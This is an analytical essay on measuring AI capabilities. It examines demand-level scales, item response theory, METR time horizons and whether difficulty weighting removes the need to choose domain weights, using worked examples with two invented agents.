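One clear advantage of the scales over item response theory is that adding a hundred new models to the study would not change any item's demand levels or any existing model's abilities. But the scales are independent only of which AI systems are tested. The rule behind the levels refers to a population of people, so a demand level is a kind of population-based difficulty for a fixed human population that nobody has tested. Zhou and colleagues describe the rule as a rule of thumb and leave proper calibration to future work.

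The rule also fits the stages of education only loosely. Far more than 3% of people finish high school, so most high school graduates would have to get a level 3 item wrong. Zhou and colleagues correctly point out that knowledge becomes more specialised at higher stages, but this does not show that success becomes ten times rarer at each stage.

They also claim that the levels form a ratio scale, so that an item at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. They explain this by saying that doubling the level halves the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) of success, but the logistic curves they fit do not have this property. For a model with an ability of 4 and a slope of 1, the log-odds are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4. Equal increases in level subtract equal amounts from the log-odds, as on any logistic scale, and level 0 has no special role.

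Choosing the capabilities also takes judgment. Zhou and colleagues count two capabilities as distinct if one can imagine many tasks that need a lot of one but not the other, even if the two go together in practice. This criterion keeps capabilities on which models do not yet differ, which factor analysis would miss. In the battery, however, the ratings for abstraction correlate above 0.8 with those for both critical thinking and logical reasoning, so these demands are hard to distinguish in the data. Zhou and colleagues expect to add scales for navigation, images and robots, among other things.

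### Old models and few hard items

The newest OpenAI model in the study is the December 2024 version of o1, so the results describe systems that are now two generations old. o1 already solved 84% of the battery, and the best models had success rates well above zero at level 5. Measuring current models would require many more items at level 5 and new rubrics for the levels above it.

The existing levels could stay as they are, and Zhou and colleagues expect that adding harder items would barely change the older models' abilities. But the rule about people could not define level 10 or above, because a level 10 item is one that somebody in a sample of ten billion people could solve, and fewer people than that are alive. Problems that no human can solve would need another definition of difficulty, such as the computed difficulty in C-test ONE.

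### Eighteen abilities and no total

Profiles rank one model above another only if it is at least as good on every scale. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solves 70% of the battery and Llama 3.1 405B solves 68%. The general pattern suggests that the DeepSeek model is stronger in reasoning and Llama in knowledge, so which is better depends on the task.

For a single item, the demand levels help to settle this. Zhou and colleagues tested a formula that compares each ability $a_i$ with the matching demand $d_i$, converts the difference into a probability and averages the results:

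$$S=\left(\frac{1}{19}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{18}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-d_i)}}\right)^r+g^r\right]\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $g$ is the chance of guessing correctly, and $r$ controls how much the lowest values count. The best value tested, $r=0.25$, gives an average AUROC of 0.76 without any training. But the formula lets strengths make up for a missing ability. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on every scale, and an item demands level 6 on one scale and nothing on the others. The model's chance of success on that scale is 12%, yet the average over the 18 scales, ignoring guessing, is 90%.

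No such formula exists for the profile as a whole, because no item specifies which abilities count. One possible total is the plain average of the 18 abilities, in which the five knowledge scales would make up 28%. Zhou and colleagues also sort the scales into ten broader groups, one of which is knowledge. If each group counted equally, knowledge would make up 10%.

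## Whether difficulty weighting removes the choice of domain weights

A profile of 18 abilities avoids domain weights by giving no total. Measuring by difficulty seems to promise more, namely a single score that needs no domain weights because it adds up results by level. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tasks from all domains lie on one difficulty scale, in the same order for every agent.
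2. Tasks of equal difficulty are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which of them a test contains.
3. A step on the scale means the same in every domain.
4. Therefore an examiner has to weight only the levels of difficulty, not the domains.

Hernández-Orallo does not draw this conclusion, because his sums by level still need a probability for each task within a level. Agents A and B from the invented example show why he can't draw it. A solves every number series up to level 9 and every planning item up to level 4, while B solves everything up to level 6 in both domains.

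### One order for tasks from every domain

This premise doesn't hold for agents A and B, because A solves series items that B fails and B solves planning items that A fails. No single order of difficulty fits both agents, so renumbering the levels can't fix the problem.

Now suppose that every agent does have a single limit that applies in every subject. An agent with a higher limit then solves everything that an agent with a lower limit solves, and more, so it gets a higher total under any set of positive domain weights. Ordinary totals therefore already rank the agents in the same order whatever the weights, without any difficulty weighting. A limit still has advantages over a total, because adding easy items to a test does not raise it and it can be used to compare agents that took different tests, but these advantages are unrelated to the choice of domain weights.

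Real language models fall between these cases. A single score predicts most, but not all, of their benchmark results reasonably well. The premise is false for pairs of models that depart from the common order, and domain weights matter when comparing those pairs.

### Tasks of equal difficulty

Two designers might agree that a series item and a planning item both belong at level 7, for example because equal shares of some population solve them. A still solves one and fails the other, so its result depends on how many of each the examiner chooses to include. B's area and hardest level are both 6 in every row of this table.

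| Share of number series at each level | A's area | Hardest level A passes at 50% | Hardest level A passes at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 9 | 4 |
| 33% | 5.67 | 4 | 4 |

A leads by area when number series, its better domain, make up more than 40% of each level. A led in the ordinary total under the same condition, so sorting the items by difficulty does not change when A leads. With a threshold, A needs a larger share, which rises as the threshold gets stricter. It needs at least 50% if passing a level means solving half of it, and at least 80% if passing means solving four fifths. The mix of domains within each level is therefore a domain weight.

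The mix can also differ between levels. Suppose levels 1 to 5 contain only number series and levels 6 to 10 only planning. A solves the first five levels and has an area of 5. If the domains swap places, A solves levels 1 to 4 and 6 to 9 and has an area of 8. Both tests are half series and half planning, and B has an area of 6 on each, so the swap moves A from below B to above it. A curve therefore requires a weight for each domain at every level, rather than the single weight per domain that a total requires.

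Something similar happened with METR's time horizons. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025, points out that the best models' horizons that year were between one and four hours, a range in which METR's suite had only 14 tasks. Most of these came from cybersecurity contests and machine learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but none of those that take two to four, and its horizon was 59 minutes.

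The longer group contained only six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests. The post's explanation, which is a guess, is that Anthropic had held back from training the model in a skill with dangerous uses. With six tasks, there could be many other reasons. But if the explanation is right, six long tasks from another field would have given the same model a longer horizon. According to the post, a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests, perhaps without meaning to. One of the researchers behind METR's original paper replied that the limited number and distribution of tasks is among the main reasons people misread the measure.

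### The size of a step

In the invented example, level 5 in planning is matched with level 5 in number series only because the designer numbered both lists from 1 to 10. Another designer might judge one step in planning to be as large as two in number series and number the planning levels 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, which would not change the agents' answers.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
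| Limit in number series | 9 | 6 |
| Limit in planning, original units | 4 | 6 |
| Limit in planning, doubled units | 8 | 12 |
| Area with an equal mix, original units | 6.5 | 6 |
| Area with an equal mix, doubled planning units | 8.5 | 9 |

The change of units reverses the ranking. It also has exactly the same effect as doubling the weight of planning. When planning makes up two thirds of every level in the original units, the areas are 5.67 and 6, which are 8.5 and 9 multiplied by two thirds. In general, if agent $j$ has a sharp limit $\ell_{j,d}$ in each domain $d$, its area is

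$$\sum_d w_d\,c_d\,\ell_{j,d}$$

where $w_d$ is the domain's share of each level and $c_d$ is the size of its units. Only the product $w_dc_d$ affects the comparison. An examiner who insists on equal shares but has no reason for the units has therefore left the weights open.

Generality also depends on the units. In the original units, B is equally able in both domains, so its generality is infinite under the 2021 definition, while A's is 0.4. In the doubled units, A's limits are 9 and 8 and B's are 6 and 12, so A's generality rises to 2 and B's falls to 0.33. Judging whether an agent is evenly able therefore requires first deciding how units of difficulty in planning compare with those in number series.

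Item response theory estimates this exchange rate from the sample of agents. If the sample has nine agents like A and one like B, 90% of the agents solve a series item at level 8 and 10% solve a planning item at level 5, so the planning item counts as far more difficult. With one agent like A and nine like B, the percentages swap, so the series item counts as far more difficult.

Human working time gives all domains a common unit, since an hour of planning lasts as long as an hour of number series. But tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for AI. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR found horizons of 50 to over 200 minutes on software, mathematics and science benchmarks, and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use benchmarks. One possible reason is that people find it trivial to click in the right place, while inaccurate clicks accounted for 75%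 of failures on OSWorld, one of the computer use benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that people solved about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds, at a time when the best AI systems solved a little over 40%. But AI systems could already quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

The OSWorld horizon is uncertain because METR had only overall scores for that benchmark and assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own suite. The gap is still large enough to show the effect of combining such domains. Suppose a system has a horizon of 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use, with METR's assumed slope of 0.6 in both. On an equal mix of the two, it succeeds half the time at 14 minutes, which is far from its horizon in either domain. That figure rises to 35 minutes if two thirds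 of the tasks at each length are software tasks, and falls to 6 minutes if two thirds are computer-use tasks.

How much harder a task becomes when its length doubles also varies by benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, models do much worse on problems that take humans longer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, METR found a strong relationship between human time and model performance for GPT-4 Turbo but a weak one for the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the data were noisy. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

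Money is no better as a common unit. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant correlation between a job's price and how well OpenAI's o1 did on it. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem similar to the tasks in other software benchmarks, where human time predicts success well.

### The levels also need weights

Even if all domains share one set of units and everyone accepts an equal mix at every level, the ranking of A and B still depends on how wide each level is. Of the two, only B solves the planning items at levels 5 and 6, and only A solves the series items at levels 7 to 9. A therefore leads by area if levels 7 to 9 together are wider than levels 5 and 6 together.

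If all levels are equally wide, A leads by 6.5 to 6. If levels 5 and 6 are each two units wide, B leads by 8 to 7.5. On a logarithmic scale that starts at level 1, the two agents tie, because the average of the logarithms of 4 and 9 is the logarithm of 6. These changes leave the order of the items and the agents' answers the same. They can reverse the ranking only because the two agents' curves cross.

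The argument's conclusion that the levels need weights allows for this choice. But weighting every level equally is also a decision, and its meaning is clear only if someone can say what makes two steps equal. Hernández-Orallo answers that each additional bit doubles the effort of a search. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* doubts, as Lewis does, that intellectual performance has such a unit, and notes that someone with twice another player's chess rating is not twice as good at chess.

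### The blend of abilities behind one IRT score

The implicit domain weights in an IRT score also determine what the score measures. If a test requires several abilities and an examiner fits a model with only one, the single estimated ability is a blend of them, which psychometricians call the *reference composite*. The documentation for ROAR, a set of reading tests from Stanford University, describes this composite as a weighted sum onto which the model projects the underlying abilities, and credits the result to two works on multidimensional IRT, Wang (1986) and Reckase (2009).

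With two uncorrelated abilities that are equally spread among the agents, Wang's weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the ones that maximise

$$\sum_i\big(a_{i1}c_1+a_{i2}c_2\big)^2\qquad\text{with } c_1^2+c_2^2=1$$

where $a_{i1}$ and $a_{i2}$ are the discriminations of item $i$ for the two abilities. The items' difficulties do not appear in the formula. What counts is how many items draw on each ability and how sharply.

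Suppose each series item has a discrimination of 1 for series ability and 0.5 for planning ability, and each planning item has the reverse. One agent has abilities of 2 in series and −1 in planning, and another has 0.5 in both. The table gives their composites, with the two weights scaled to sum to 1.

| Items in the test | Weight of the series ability | Agent with 2 and −1 | Agent with 0.5 and 0.5 |
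|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many series items | 56% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Equal numbers | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Twice as many planning items | 44% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Equal numbers, planning discriminations doubled | 39% | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The test designer decides which agent comes first by choosing the items. Doubling the discriminations of the planning items moves the blend further than doubling the number of items, because the formula squares the discriminations. An item with twice the discrimination is twice as sensitive to the ability and counts twice as much in the score, so it has the effect of four ordinary items.

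A model can fit well even when its score blends several abilities. Leucht and Miller (1992), in *Unidimensional calibrations and interpretations of composite traits for multidimensional tests*, simulated tests that measure several abilities and modelled the composite in two stages. The estimates became more robust and the scores easier to interpret, with almost no loss of fit. If two models fit the same answers about equally well, comparing their fit does little to show which one describes the abilities properly.

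The Epoch Capabilities Index does the same with whole benchmarks. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their domain. Which domains count as specialised depends on the benchmarks in the index. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet mastered, and it leaves out those without a score between 0 and 1, such as ratings from head-to-head comparisons. These rules are sensible, but "economically valuable" is a judgement about which work matters, and a different judgement would produce a different mix of benchmarks.

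### Choosing by solution, or by a fixed machine

One way to avoid setting domain weights by hand is to sample solutions instead of tasks. Policy-general intelligence, for example, gives every solution of the same difficulty an equal chance of being chosen. This protects a test against padding. If the same program plans routes by road and inside buildings, splitting route planning in two adds no new solution.

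The mix of domains then depends on how many solutions each domain has, which varies with the programming language. Suppose that at every level from 5 to 9, one language has 30 programs that solve number series and 10 that solve planning items. Number series then make up 75% of those levels, and A leads B by 7.75 to 6. If another language has 10 number series programs and 30 planning programs at each of those levels, A scores 5.25 and B leads. If a language has two names for the same planning instruction, some planning programs are counted twice.

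The examiner also has to choose a task for each program. Hernández-Orallo considered favouring the tasks with the shortest description given the program, but rejected this because it would leave the notion of difficulty "completely mangled". He instead favours tasks that are simple in themselves, so the choice again depends on the reference machine. He adds that the procedure stops working if the number of computing steps decides whether a solution is acceptable, because the probability of a solution at a given level then depends on the task.

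Fixing one reference machine for everybody makes the choice public and keeps it the same from test to test. But the choice of machine affects the mix of items as well as their difficulty. All three machines in C-test ONE started from the same 107 valid items. By Hernández-Orallo's counts, 25% of the items that Qwen3-14B certified combine two or more recalled lists, compared with 16% for each of the other two machines. A different language model picked the themes, so the weight of cuisine or folklore depends on what that model happened to propose.

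### Human time and the mix of paid work

Human time has one advantage over bits, because employers who pay by the hour have a reason to count an hour of accounting the same as an hour of programming, regardless of which is harder for an AI system.

Measuring difficulty by human time does not determine which tasks of each length to include. METR says a two-hour horizon does not mean a system can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. The benchmarks in METR's comparison of domains barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Holmes and Schmitt similarly regard their horizons for mathematical problems as summaries of one benchmark, not as fixed properties of the models.

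An examiner could use labour statistics to weight each occupation by its share of paid hours at each task length. Those weights would be good for predicting effects on employment, but they would still be domain weights, and a hospital would want different ones.

### Scoring by the weakest or the strongest domain

Scoring by the weakest domain suits a job in which one missing skill ruins the result. B beats A by 6 to 4 on this score, while scoring by the strongest domain puts A ahead. Neither score uses weights, but both require a common unit across domains, and doubling the units of planning reverses both rankings.

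| Score | A | B | A, planning doubled | B, planning doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest domain | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Strongest domain | 9 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

These scores also depend on the list of domains. Splitting planning into two equal halves does not change the weakest score, which is an improvement on a total. Splitting it into parts on which an agent does unequally well can lower the weakest score but never raise it. If the examiner divides the domains finely enough, every agent has some narrow domain in which it can do nothing, and every agent's weakest score falls to zero. The strongest score has the opposite fault, since it favours narrow agents such as the programs that solve only arithmetic progressions.

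### Ranking only when one agent is at least as good everywhere

The remaining option is to rank agents by their ability profiles, placing one above another only if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. This needs neither weights nor a common unit, so stretching one domain's scale doesn't change any comparison. However, it leaves many pairs of agents unranked, including A and B.

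The number of pairs that can still be ranked depends on how strongly abilities correlate across domains. If abilities in $n$ domains are independent, the chance that one of two randomly chosen agents is better in all of them is $2^{1-n}$, or 50% for two domains and 0.2% for ten. If the abilities are normally distributed and every pair of domains correlates at 0.5, the chance is $2/(n+1)$, or 67% for two domains and 18% for ten. Adding a domain can only remove rankings, so the choice of domains still has some influence. For example, an examiner who leaves out planning can rank A above B.

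People who can't agree on one weight may still agree on a range, which is a compromise between this rule and a full set of weights. If they all put the weight of number series between 45% and 60%, A has the higher total for each of them. But if the range is 30% to 60%, the order depends on the purpose.

Of these proposals, only ranking one agent above another when it is at least as good in every domain avoids both domain weights and a common unit of difficulty across domains. However, it gives no ranking when each agent is better in some domain. Measuring difficulty by human time or with a reference machine provides a common unit, but someone still has to choose the weights. Choosing tasks by their solutions sets the weights but makes them depend on a programming language. Scoring agents by their weakest or strongest domain requires no weights but still requires a common unit.

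### One general choice instead of many

Defenders of difficulty weighting can accept all this and still argue that one general choice is less arbitrary than many separate ones. With ten domain weights, a designer can adjust each one until a favoured system comes first. But adopting human time or a reference machine as the measure fixes the difficulty of every task at once, including tasks nobody has written yet, so the designer can't move one task without moving others.

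Evidence can also show that a difficulty scale is wrong. If agents succeed as often on the supposedly hard items as on the easy ones, the scale has failed. No comparable result could show that mathematics should count for 12% of a total rather than 10%. This testability seems to me the stronger half of the defence, but it applies to the order of the items and not to the mix of domains within a level. A's results fit a scale with 80% number series at each level better than one with 50%, but that is no reason to think number series should make up 80%.

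The number of choices is also misleading on its own. Hernández-Orallo's criticism of Legg and Hutter's formula implies that a single choice of reference machine can encode any list of domain weights. That choice is arbitrary unless the examiner had a reason for it unrelated to the agents or the domains.

Defenders can add that the mix matters less when abilities go together. For people, Hernández-Orallo notes, a score on the general factor *g* depends less on the mix of tasks than an IQ score does. The effect of correlated abilities is easy to calculate. If every pair of domains has the same correlation $r$, the totals from two tests with $n$ different domains each correlate at

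$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For ten domains this is 0.53 when $r$ is 0.1 and 0.96 when $r$ is 0.68, the median correlation Epoch AI found between benchmarks from different categories. Two broad tests with no domain in common should therefore rank language models similarly. Even at 0.96, if scores are normally distributed, the tests would put about one pair of models in ten in opposite orders, mostly pairs with nearly equal scores. The calculation uses plain totals with equal weights, so it shows that covering many domains makes a ranking depend less on which domains are chosen, even without any measure of difficulty.

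The defence therefore holds under fairly specific conditions. The designer must fix the difficulty measure, and the rule for drawing tasks within each level, before seeing the agents' results. The reason for choosing the measure must come from outside the test, as it does when an employer cares about hours of work. Other measures with equally good reasons must produce nearly the same ranking. Under these conditions, one general choice is better than ten separate weights, especially for systems that people will use on tasks nobody can list in advance.

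The case for difficulty weighting is weaker when the tasks are known. A company that needs planning twice as often as number series has a better basis for its domain weights than any difficulty scale, and it should buy B.
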